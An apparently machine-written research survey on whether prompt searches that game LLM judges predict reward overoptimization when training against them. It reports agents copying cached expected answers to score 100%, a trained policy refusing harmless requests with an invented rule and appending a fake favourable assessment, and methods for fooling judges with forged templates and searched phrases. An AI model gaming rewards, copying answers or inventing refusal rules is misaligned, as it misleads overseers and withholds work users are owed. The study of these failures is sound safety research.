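# Does gaming an LLM judge with prompts predict overoptimization in training?

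## What is inferred when a prompt search games an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores other models' outputs, or picks the better of two, according to written instructions. Developers use judges where no program can check an answer, as with summaries, advice or legal analysis, and they often go on to optimize a system against the judge's scores. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to explain tax rules clearly. A judge rates each explanation from 1 to 10, but when two explanations are equally clear, it tends to rate the longer one slightly higher. The company runs a prompt search, a program that repeatedly rewrites the chatbot's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. After a few dozen rewrites, the winning instructions contain the line "elaborate fully". The average rating has risen from 7.2 to 7.4 and the explanations are twice as long, but tax advisers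 who compare old and new explanations without knowing which is which find the new ones no clearer.

So far the damage is easy to undo, since someone can delete the line. But suppose the company now plans to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning against the same judge. That training would store whatever it finds in the model's weights. Whether the prompt episode is a small preview of that training depends on what the company wants to conclude from it.

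A judge that favours longer answers is a convenient illustration but probably not typical of judges in 2026. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran the same bias tests on seven LLM judges and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five judges from 2026 penalized it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no preference for length in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, though it warns against generalizing from one rubric. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the preference depended on the model family, with three judges favouring longer answers, Claude leaning towards shorter ones and GPT-4o close to neutral. A developer therefore has to find out how a particular judge responds to length.

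### Proxy reward and gold reward

A reward model does much the same job as an LLM judge. Developers take a language model, replace its text output with a single number, and fit that number to a record of which outputs people (or other models) preferred. The term "learned evaluator" covers both. Once someone starts optimizing the evaluator's score, that score is the proxy reward. The gold reward is an independent measure of the quality actually wanted. In the example, the judge's rating is the proxy reward and the advisers' verdict is the gold reward. The advisers can be wrong too, since they may overlook an error in a rule they rarely use.

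Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* how this happens with learned evaluators. At first, high scores correlate with real quality. Optimization then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered, where superficial features can dominate the score. An output that scores well above its real quality is an exploit.

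Overoptimization is a narrower term. Let π stand for the policy, meaning the model together with its prompt, treated as a distribution over outputs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes Ĵ(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy and J(π) for its average gold reward. Overoptimization occurs between steps t and t+1 when Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) while J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ). The tax chatbot's proxy reward rose while its gold reward stayed the same. This is gaming but not yet overoptimization, because the explanations did not get measurably worse.

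An optimizer can exploit a judge's errors only if they favour some outputs over others. If a judge rates every output exactly one point too high, it still ranks them correctly, so an optimizer gains nothing from the error.

### How a prompt search and a training run use the score

Three common ways to optimize against a score are to revise the prompt without changing the weights, to sample several outputs (say, 16) and return the one with the highest proxy reward (best-of-n), and to update the weights by reinforcement learning. Wahi notes that when a judge scores longer answers higher, all three methods favor length. The prompt gains an instruction to elaborate, best-of-n tends to pick the longest candidate, and reinforcement learning makes the model wordy.

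*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompt optimizer that keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round, the optimizer draws one of the prompts that hold the top score on at least one task, because a search that always revises the current leader tends to get stuck. It runs the system with that prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects the outputs, the scores and any text the evaluator produced while scoring. A language model uses this material to revise the prompt and try to fix what went wrong. The optimizer then runs the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score improves, it adds the new prompt to the pool and scores it on a larger set of tasks. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best average on that larger set.

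For the tax chatbot, the judge might comment that several explanations are "clear, but could go into more depth". The reflecting model turns this into the instruction "elaborate fully", the ratings go up on the second run, and the instruction stays in the prompt. Nobody consults the tax advisers during the round. Developers run such loops on commercial work, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports several months of gamed scores from them.

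Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human preference labels with a model's judgements. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) describes a version it calls canonical, in which an LLM compares two outputs and assigns each a probability of being the better one. The researchers run each comparison twice, reversing the order of the outputs the second time, and average the results. They then train a reward model to reproduce these preferences. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes outputs that scored above a baseline more likely and the others less likely.

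Lee and colleagues also introduced a direct variant, which drops the reward model. The LLM rates each output from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability P(i) that the LLM gives to each rating i:

s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

The researchers then rescale s to lie between −1 and 1. Even very small changes in the judge's probabilities affect this score. Suppose the tax chatbot's judge puts 80% on a rating of 7 and 20% on an 8, so that s = 7.2, and padding the answer shifts these probabilities to 60% and 40%. The most likely rating is still 7, but s has risen to 7.4, so the update will favour the padded version. Lukassen and colleagues measured such shifts in typed decision models, which are judges that return probabilities without writing any text. They tested four kinds of irrelevant cue, including invented citations and an emotional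 tone. On 19 to 24% of prompts, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. They note that a cue can change a training reward without ever changing a verdict.

Many training runs subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from the original. The penalty is based on KL divergence (in nats), which is zero when the two models' output distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It slows both the drift towards exploits and legitimate learning.

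Training against a flawed judge can improve a policy and make its outputs longer in the same run. The policies Lee and colleagues trained wrote longer summaries and answers than the models they started from, but human raters still preferred them, even after a correction for length.

### Four different conclusions

The modest conclusion from the tax example is that the flaw exists, so training could exploit it. One good case is enough to support this conclusion. The company needs outputs on fresh questions where the rating rose but an independent reader found no gain. The ratings must come from the judge it will train against, with the same model version, rubric and method of extracting the score. The company also needs some reason to think that the chatbot will write such outputs during training, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples. *Prompt Optimization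 Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) suggests using prompt search in roughly this way, to discover bugs in training environments. The search produces a list of flaws to fix, but it doesn't show whether training would have found them.

Comparing judges requires more evidence. Suppose a prompt search games one judge after 50 rounds and another only after 500. The company might expect the first to be overoptimized more in training as well, and choose the second. No single episode of gaming can support that expectation. Testing it would require several judges, each used in a prompt search and, separately, in a training run with the same starting model, questions and gold measure, to see whether the judges rank the same way in both.

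Agreement with reference labels can't replace either ranking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares candidate judges for training by how often they match a reference panel's majority vote on one model's responses to 2,000 medical and science prompts. That is a sensible way to compare judges on ordinary outputs. But as Wahi points out in the paper on optimizing the score, a judge can score well on agreement and still make a small class of mistakes that are too rare to affect the agreement figure, which an optimizer then finds.

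It is more ambitious still to forecast how far the gold reward will fall in training, and after how many updates. The company would need gold measurements at many points during both the prompt search and training, a common scale for how much optimization each has applied, and a formula fitted on some judges and then tested on training runs with others. Researchers have drawn curves of proxy and gold reward for training against reward models. A prompt search is a poor basis for extrapolating to those curves, because it moves in a few jumps, each a rewritten instruction, and usually nobody measures the gold reward in between. KL divergence could in principle serve as the common scale, but estimating it for a whole output can take a lot of compute or be noisy, and a hosted model may not expose the necessary probabilities.

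When a prompt search finds no flaw in a judge, the judge is less likely to have one, but it may still be unsafe to train against. How much less likely depends on the search's detection rate, the share of exploitable flaws it would catch. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all judges have a flaw that training would exploit, and that the search finds it in 60% of those judges and never raises a false alarm. After an empty search, the probability of such a flaw drops from 50% to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, which is still far too high to call the judge safe. To learn the real detection rate, someone would have to take judges with flaws that training is known to exploit and count how many of those flaws the search finds.

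Existing results give some reason to doubt that a prompt search would find every exploit. In two of the three environments that Biddulph and colleagues built, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. The shortfall may come partly from legitimate skill that is hard to put into words and partly from exploits that the search missed.

### What makes an optimizer strong

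People who make any of these inferences usually assume that prompt search is a weak optimizer and reinforcement learning is a strong one. "Strong" here combines three different properties: which behaviours a method can reach, how many judge calls it uses, and how much information each call returns.

The clearest reason to think training is the stronger method is the range of behaviour it can reach. A prompt can only elicit behaviour that the fixed model produces in response to some text, whereas weight updates can make common what was vanishingly rare before. Best-of-n is the most confined, because it returns only what the model has already sampled. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for 16 samples. Limiting a prompt's length gives no similar bound, and even a short text can change a model's behaviour greatly, in ways that are hard to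 predict from reading it. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful additions to a maths prompt, and it found a few irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 76% to 10%, apparently because the model took a formatting instruction literally and ended most answers with a placeholder.

Training also usually makes more judge calls than prompt search does. Agrawal and colleagues compared the two on the open model Qwen3 8B. Prompt optimization used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task, where a rollout is one run of the system plus its scoring. The reinforcement learning baseline, GRPO, which scores several outputs for the same prompt against one another, used 24,000. The number of calls matters most for faint flaws. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point across outputs, comparing eight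 outputs with eight others gives a standard error of 0.5 points, too large to detect the 0.2 points that the tax judge gives for length. With 400 outputs on each side, the standard error falls to 0.07 and the preference is clear. Over a long run, reinforcement learning can therefore pick up a preference too faint to detect in a small batch.

The amount of information per call points the other way. A whole-number rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. In rubric-based training, a judge may answer a yes-or-no question for each criterion (*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has 7 to 20 per prompt), but the weight update still uses a single number. A prompt optimizer can use all the answers and the judge's reasons for them. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes evaluators whose number can go to a training algorithm while their written critique goes to GEPA. From a remark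 that an answer "could go into more depth", the optimizer can learn in one call what training has to infer from a great many ratings. This presumably explains much of why GEPA needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training tasks to reach its best results (most of its budget went to choosing between candidates), and why it finished ahead of GRPO on five of the six tasks.

A prompt search may therefore be unable to produce some behaviors that training can, even while it gets more information from the judge. It may miss an exploit that no instruction can elicit, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that training will find nothing. The extra information makes it less reliable to rank judges by how easily a prompt search games them. A judge that explains its ratings at length gives a prompt optimizer far more to work with than a terse one, even if training, which uses only the numerical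 ratings, would exploit the two equally.

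## Which flaws in LLM judges have prompt searches exposed?

Wahi's production study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2 September 2026), describes eleven ways scores went wrong in prompt-optimization loops. Wahi ran about fifty iterations over several months on ten evaluation suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Nine suites cover contracts and compliance documents, and the tenth covers code quality in 54 software repositories.

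In one kind of loop, an optimizer rewrites the instructions of an agent that reviews documents, and keeps a rewrite only if the agent's pass rate does not fall. In the other, the optimizer rewrites the judge's own instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings.

Only some of the eleven failures are evidence about LLM judges. A score can be wrong because the judge rates the wrong outputs higher, because the surrounding code mishandles the judge's replies, because the reference labels are wrong, or because the agent can look up the answers. Only the first cause is direct evidence about a learned evaluator, since a developer can fix the other three without changing the judge.

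### The judge's preferences

In the compliance suites, each case gets three marks: one for the decision on a clause, one for quoting the right passage, and one for giving reasons that match a human reviewer's. An LLM judge awards the third. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. Without any hint from earlier rewrites, the optimizer exploited this by changing the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The judge's acceptance rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but according to Wahi, the agent became no better at finding defects.

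The case shows that wording alone could change this judge's scores a lot, but it is less clear how much of the new score was undeserved. Wahi also describes a rationale judge that failed an agent for omitting a standard phrase, even though the agent had flagged the right clause and given a valid reason. If the judge had been failing many sound explanations, part of the rise corrected those mistakes. Checking this would require reading the explanations, which Wahi does not report doing. Wahi also gives no figures for defect-finding. The percentages are hard to interpret too. The compliance suites have between 9 and 19 cases, and neither percentage matches a whole number of cases in any full suite (23.1% would be 3 out of 13, for example, but no suite has 13 cases), so the two rates may not cover the same cases.

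Wahi found other faults in the judge's preferences without an optimizer, by comparing its ratings of code with those of human experts. One service allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, which crashes the program under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and the expert gave it 1. A library contained live credentials and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave it a 4 and called its error handling defensive. In a contract suite, a judge failed an agent for flagging an illegal three-year term instead of a stray semicolon. An optimizer could presumably exploit the leniency towards tidy-looking code, but Wahi reports no search that did.

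Wahi describes such trouble as uncommon. On the largest suite, with 100 contract cases, none of the study's safeguards flagged a problem. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points (nine cases) on the 81 cases available to the optimizer and by 10.5 points (two cases) on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats this as the study's one defensible sign of generalization, and it is evidence against the prompt having memorized cases. But an LLM judge scored both groups, and a prompt tuned to that judge's preferences would also have raised both pass rates, so the held-out results don't show whether the contracts got better.

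### The scoring code

In an early version of the loop that tunes the judge, the optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then had no criteria to grade against and wrote prose without the expected rating fields, so the scoring program silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop promoted the placeholder prompt as its best candidate.

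Always giving a score of 3 can produce a lower average error than a real judge because, on a five-point scale, a 3 is never off by more than two points. Suppose experts rate three repositories 1, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge rates them 4, 4 and 5. The average error is about 1.7 points for the judge and 1.0 for a constant 3.

The winning score contained no judgement of the code, so it gives no information about which code the judge would score highly. A training run that used the same parser might exploit the same fault, but that fault is in the parser rather than the judge. Loops without an LLM judge can fail similarly. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of runs in which agents optimize algorithms and GPU kernels using feedback from executed code. It studies cases where an agent raises an easy-to-compute measure of performance, but the result under more realistic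 evaluation doesn't improve or gets worse.

### Labels and leaked answers

A fault in the labels did more damage to the agent. Wahi's pipeline turned reviewers' feedback into labels by searching for a certain string. If the string was missing, the pipeline labelled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires. The agent flagged the omission, the judge compared its answer with the wrong label and counted a false alarm, and the optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. This is overoptimization by the definition in the previous section, but the judge had applied the label correctly, and a more capable judge using the same label would have pushed the optimizer toward the same deletion.

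The most inflated scores came from early runs in which agents used file tools to open cached results of previous evaluations, left in their working folders, and copy out the expected answers. On a suite of 47 contract cases, the agent scored 100% this way, but 68.1% after Wahi removed the cached files and the file tools. Across six suites, the cheating runs all reached 100%, while isolated runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The gap may slightly overstate the effect of cheating, because some cases in one isolated baseline timed out when the prompt still included an instruction to read a file.

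A mistake in the test suite revealed the cheating. To match the reference answer in one contract case, an agent had to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract supports that answer, so an agent that passed the case had to have seen it. Wahi has since added impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Rogero (2026) concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests, which makes such leaks more likely to matter.

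Wahi groups the copied answers with the copied vocabulary under reward hacking, but they need different fixes. Blocking access to the files wouldn't stop a judge from overvaluing certain words, and a better judge would still accept a correct answer that the agent had copied. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes rewards that describe the task badly, which need a better specification, from reward signals that the agent can control, which need an architecture that removes that control.

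### Rewriting the judge's rubric

A company that finds a bias in its judge will probably try to fix it by changing the rubric. Wahi tried this on the code-quality judge, with little success. Under the original rubric, the judge's rating matched the reference exactly on 25 of the 54 repositories, or 46.3%. Four successive revisions tightened definitions, capped the score for known defects and added verification steps, but after each one the judge still matched on only 23 to 25 repositories. In the sixth round, Wahi left the rubric text alone and made the judge write its rationale before its score instead of after. The judge then matched on 28 repositories, or 51.9%, and its average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

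Wahi attributes the gain to the order in which a language model writes. A model that gives a 4 first tends to then justify it, but requiring it to list the defects first can let them affect the score.

The size of the gain depends on the starting point. Wahi measures it from the fifth round, which was the worst of the five at 42.6%. The new order produced three more exact matches than the original rubric. The reference ratings for 15 repositories came from senior engineers, and those for the other 39 came from a model tuned to the engineers' ratings, so over most of the suite the study measures how well one model agrees with another.

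This also complicates a result that Wahi presents as overfitting. A judge prompt tuned on 15 repositories matched human ratings exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of all 54. These are probably the same 15 that the engineers rated. If so, the other 39 were new to the judge and also had different labellers, and either difference could have lowered the agreement.

The study's other limits apply to all its figures. It has one author, who used a single proprietary model family and measured each pass rate in a single run. Outsiders cannot inspect the software. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case, which makes the jump from 23% to 80% more credible but gives much less support to the result involving three repositories. Wahi also collected the failures while doing other work, so the counts don't show how common each kind is.

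### Fixed texts that win on benchmarks

Some earlier experiments searched for outputs that a judge would score highly, rather than for prompts that would lead a model to write them. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question, on three chatbot benchmarks with a GPT-4 model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares two answers to each of 805 instructions, the best fixed text had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, while the best verified entry from a real model had 57.5%. The same method scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

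Zheng and colleagues obtained high win rates from a GPT-4 judge with a text that imitated the benchmark's layout for presenting answers, which caused the judge to misidentify the answers it was supposed to compare. A handwritten version of the text had a win rate of 76.8%, and a random search using ten public instructions then found a prefix that raised it to 86.5%. Texts that only tried to be persuasive, for instance by claiming to meet every criterion, had win rates below 1%.

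Search mattered much more when Llama-3-8B was the judge. After the length correction, the handwritten text won only 2.9% of the time, while the searched version won 95.4%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the smaller model followed instructions less well and was therefore harder to mislead with a forged form. A developer who had tried only the handwritten text would have thought this judge fairly safe.

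The null-model result is partly due to a flaw in the judge, which scored worthless text highly, but that flaw is in how the judge processes its template, not in its criteria for a good answer. The scoring formula also contributed, because its length correction favoured the best text on AlpacaEval 2.0 for being short and raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found a fault closer to the judge's own scoring by searching for short phrases that would raise the rating of any summary or chat reply when added to the end. The search built a phrase one word at a time, keeping the word that raised the average rating most. It used a small open model, FlanT5-xl, as the judge and needed only 40 summaries. Adding four words raised the average rating for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, although the words did not improve the summaries.

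The same kind of search had little effect when the judge compared two summaries, raising the average probability that it preferred the altered summary only from 50% to 51.3%. Raina and colleagues reason that a phrase can raise a rating by giving the judge unfamiliar input, whereas in a comparison the phrase has to work against any text the summary might be compared with. Their ratings were probability-weighted averages, like the reward in the direct form of RLAIF that Lee and colleagues tested, so the result is relevant to how developers turn a judge into a reward.

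Phrases found on one judge worked unevenly on others. Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 all gave inflated ratings for the continuity of a conversation, but the phrases had less effect on the larger models' ratings of overall quality, and results on summaries were mixed. A policy in training also might never write text as strange as these phrases or the forged forms.

### Revising an essay against its judge

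In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used ordinary prose and no adversary. They started with 23 college application essays by human applicants. One copy of a model rated each essay and suggested improvements, another copy rewrote it, and the two repeated this for five rounds. Three annotators graded each version against the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

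When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's ratings rose well above the human ratings. In the last round, the judge's ratings held steady while the human ratings fell. The judge and the humans both saw continued improvement on only one part of the rubric, grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human ratings levelled off after the first rewrite or dropped in the later rounds.

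The researchers then gave each version to a fresh copy of GPT-3.5, with the same rubric but none of the earlier conversation, and its ratings stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the writer were given different numbers of previous rounds. The judge's error seems to have depended mostly on the history it shared with the writer, not on a general preference for the rewritten essays. Reinforcement learning usually gives the judge one output at a time without this history, so the fault might not appear there even with the same judge.

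With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's ratings were still too high, but the human ratings also rose in later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible. Pan, Jones and colleagues, a different group, concluded in *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that neither prompting nor scale mitigates the problem. They may disagree because the second group measured harmful side effects, such as posts becoming more toxic as a model revised them for engagement, while the essay study measured whether the judge and human readers agreed under one rubric.

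### Newer judges

Most of the judges in these experiments are several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a test of the 2024 texts on 2026 frontier models. For *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues screened 863 works and reviewed 45, but the judges in the attacks they cover mostly date from 2023 to 2025. In one comparison they report, attempts to slip instructions to the judge succeeded 50–68% of the time against open models and 27–44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Committees of seven dissimilar models cut the success rate to 10–19%, which suggests that judges do not all share many of these weaknesses.

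How developers set up a judge can matter as much as which model they choose. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tried 15 attacks on 10 judges and found no model family that was robust against all of them. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, it also found that changing only the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points, and that judges of translations were much easier to mislead than judges of mathematics.

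An optimizer could sometimes exploit a judge with very simple responses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the judge has a reference answer and only has to decide whether a response agrees with it. GPT-4o and Claude 4 still accepted some responses containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Al Masoud and colleagues report false acceptance rates of up to 80 or 90%, which they attribute to the judge's tendency to solve the problem itself instead of checking the response. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a training study, finds a related weakness in judges without a reference answer, whose verdicts on answers they can see don't track whether those answers are correct.

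Al Masoud and colleagues describe BiasScope, a 2026 system that deliberately searches for flaws in judges. One model repeatedly proposes possible biases and tests whether each causes a judge to err. Even powerful judges were wrong more than half the time on a benchmark designed for such stress tests, so that error rate can't be applied to ordinary outputs.

In another 2026 experiment in their review, researchers searched over the wording of the rubric and found edits that left the judge's agreement with humans on a standard benchmark intact but lowered its accuracy elsewhere, by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the edited rubrics as better written than the originals. The edits affected Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 alike, so using a different judge would have offered little protection in this case.

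*SLMJury* (2026) reports more encouraging results from giving small judges six personas, including a strict and a lenient one. Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed between 89.32% and 89.40%, and Qwen3-4B's varied by 1.39 points. However, an exploit changes the output being judged rather than the judge's instructions, so a judge could pass this test and still overvalue a preamble full of the right words. Individual verdicts can also change while accuracy stays stable, if a persona corrects about as many mistakes as it introduces.

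## What happens when a model is trained against a learned evaluator?

Wahi's prompt searches recorded a judge's score at every step but seldom an independent measure of quality. Training studies more often record both, using a method from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings at every checkpoint would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with both that model and the gold model.

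The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas describe the gold reward well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The constant α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers fit both constants separately for each method.

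The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

The constants in this example are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per question. The gain at that point is 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8 standard deviations. If training continues to 64 nats, the gain shrinks to about 1.35.

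In these experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the formula, the gold reward returns to its starting level when d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. A run that peaked at step 400 would have lost its whole gain by about step 1,090, if the formula held that far. The formula fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at up to n = 60,000, so the evidence for it extends beyond the data used to choose it.

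Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold reward, both while gold reward was rising and while it was falling. The study therefore advises against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first, but it reached a higher peak in gold reward. This similarity gives some hope of learning about training from a weaker optimizer, although the study did not include prompt search.

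A larger reward model lowered β and so allowed a higher peak. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. A KL penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run sooner would have.

Quality can also rise and then fall when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as DPO, which update the policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It used GPT-4's judgments of summaries as the gold measure. Under loose KL limits, quality often peaked after the first quarter of the data and then declined. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results,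 but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

### How much the evaluator's data can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the best achievable gain depends on the data behind the evaluator. They consider a reward model fitted to M pairwise comparisons and a policy that may move at most K nats from its starting point. In their model the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

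σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across outputs and p is the share of all outputs that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Leaving out the constants, performance grows as √min(log M, K).

A policy that moves K nats can do about as well as picking the best of e^K outputs, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and only about 2pM of those are candidates for the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the rest, so moving beyond about ln(2pM) nats brings no reliable gain. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on reliable gain by only 37%.

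To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M to show which fits better, but √log M had a clearer advantage for the larger reward models when the labels were noise-free.

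The experiments used best-of-n and a method that reweights outputs the model has already written, but the researchers leave policy training to future work. The formula gives only an upper bound, so it does not predict how far the gold reward will fall once a policy moves too far. A company using an off-the-shelf LLM judge also has no obvious value for M, because nobody fitted that judge to comparisons for the company's task.

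### Judges that reason before they score

The reward models in these scaling studies score an output directly. Many newer judges write out their reasoning before giving a score, and they agree better with reference labels on benchmarks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether these reasoning judges are also better to train against.

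The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which rated outputs from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of its ratings. Some of these judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give a rating straight away. Others, with up to 8 billion, also learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation) and then had a short round of reinforcement learning, which mainly taught them to keep to the format.

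Liu and colleagues trained three small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the probability-weighted average rating, as in the direct variant of RLAIF that Lee and colleagues tested. During training, the training judge and the gold judge both rated the policies' answers to held-out prompts.

Training against judges that gave a rating straight away led to overoptimization at every judge size. Most policies eventually earned the top rating of 9 from the training judge, while the gold judge's ratings fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and led to a higher peak in the gold judge's ratings, much as a larger reward model had in 2022. Every policy trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge exploited it, at each of the four KL penalty strengths tested. Giving the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the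 gold judge, didn't prevent this either.

The policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their gold ratings rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. But when the researchers read about a hundred of the Llama policy's outputs, they found that it consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on habits, citing a rule it had made up. It then added a favourable assessment of its own refusal, formatted to look as if it came from outside the answer. The gold judge rated these refusals highly.

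The gold judge already had instructions to give very poor ratings to outputs crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote those instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. Wahi's rewrites of a code-quality rubric had similarly little effect.

The outputs also misled a judge that had no part in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. On the creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6% with the benchmark's correction for style and 85.6% without it. OpenAI's much larger o3 scored 92.4% with the correction. The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the technical prompts, and the policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

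Asking a judge to compare outputs instead of rating them gave no protection here. Raina and colleagues had found that a short added phrase could inflate ratings but hardly affected comparisons. When Liu and colleagues trained the Llama model against a reasoning judge that compares pairs, the model learned to add invented requirements to the user's request. Its own answer met these requirements, but a rival answer might not. The model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts.

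A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training was a poor predictor of what happened during training. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Did gold ratings keep rising with the proxy reward? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
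| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Yes, through deceptive outputs |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Yes, through deceptive outputs |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 86.0 | No |
| 8B, distilled from very short reasoning | 79.9 | No |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the six, but training against it still failed. One likely reason, which Wahi gave, is that agreement on ordinary outputs can miss the rare mistakes an optimizer finds. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that the result of training depends on how accurate the proxy reward is among the best outputs.

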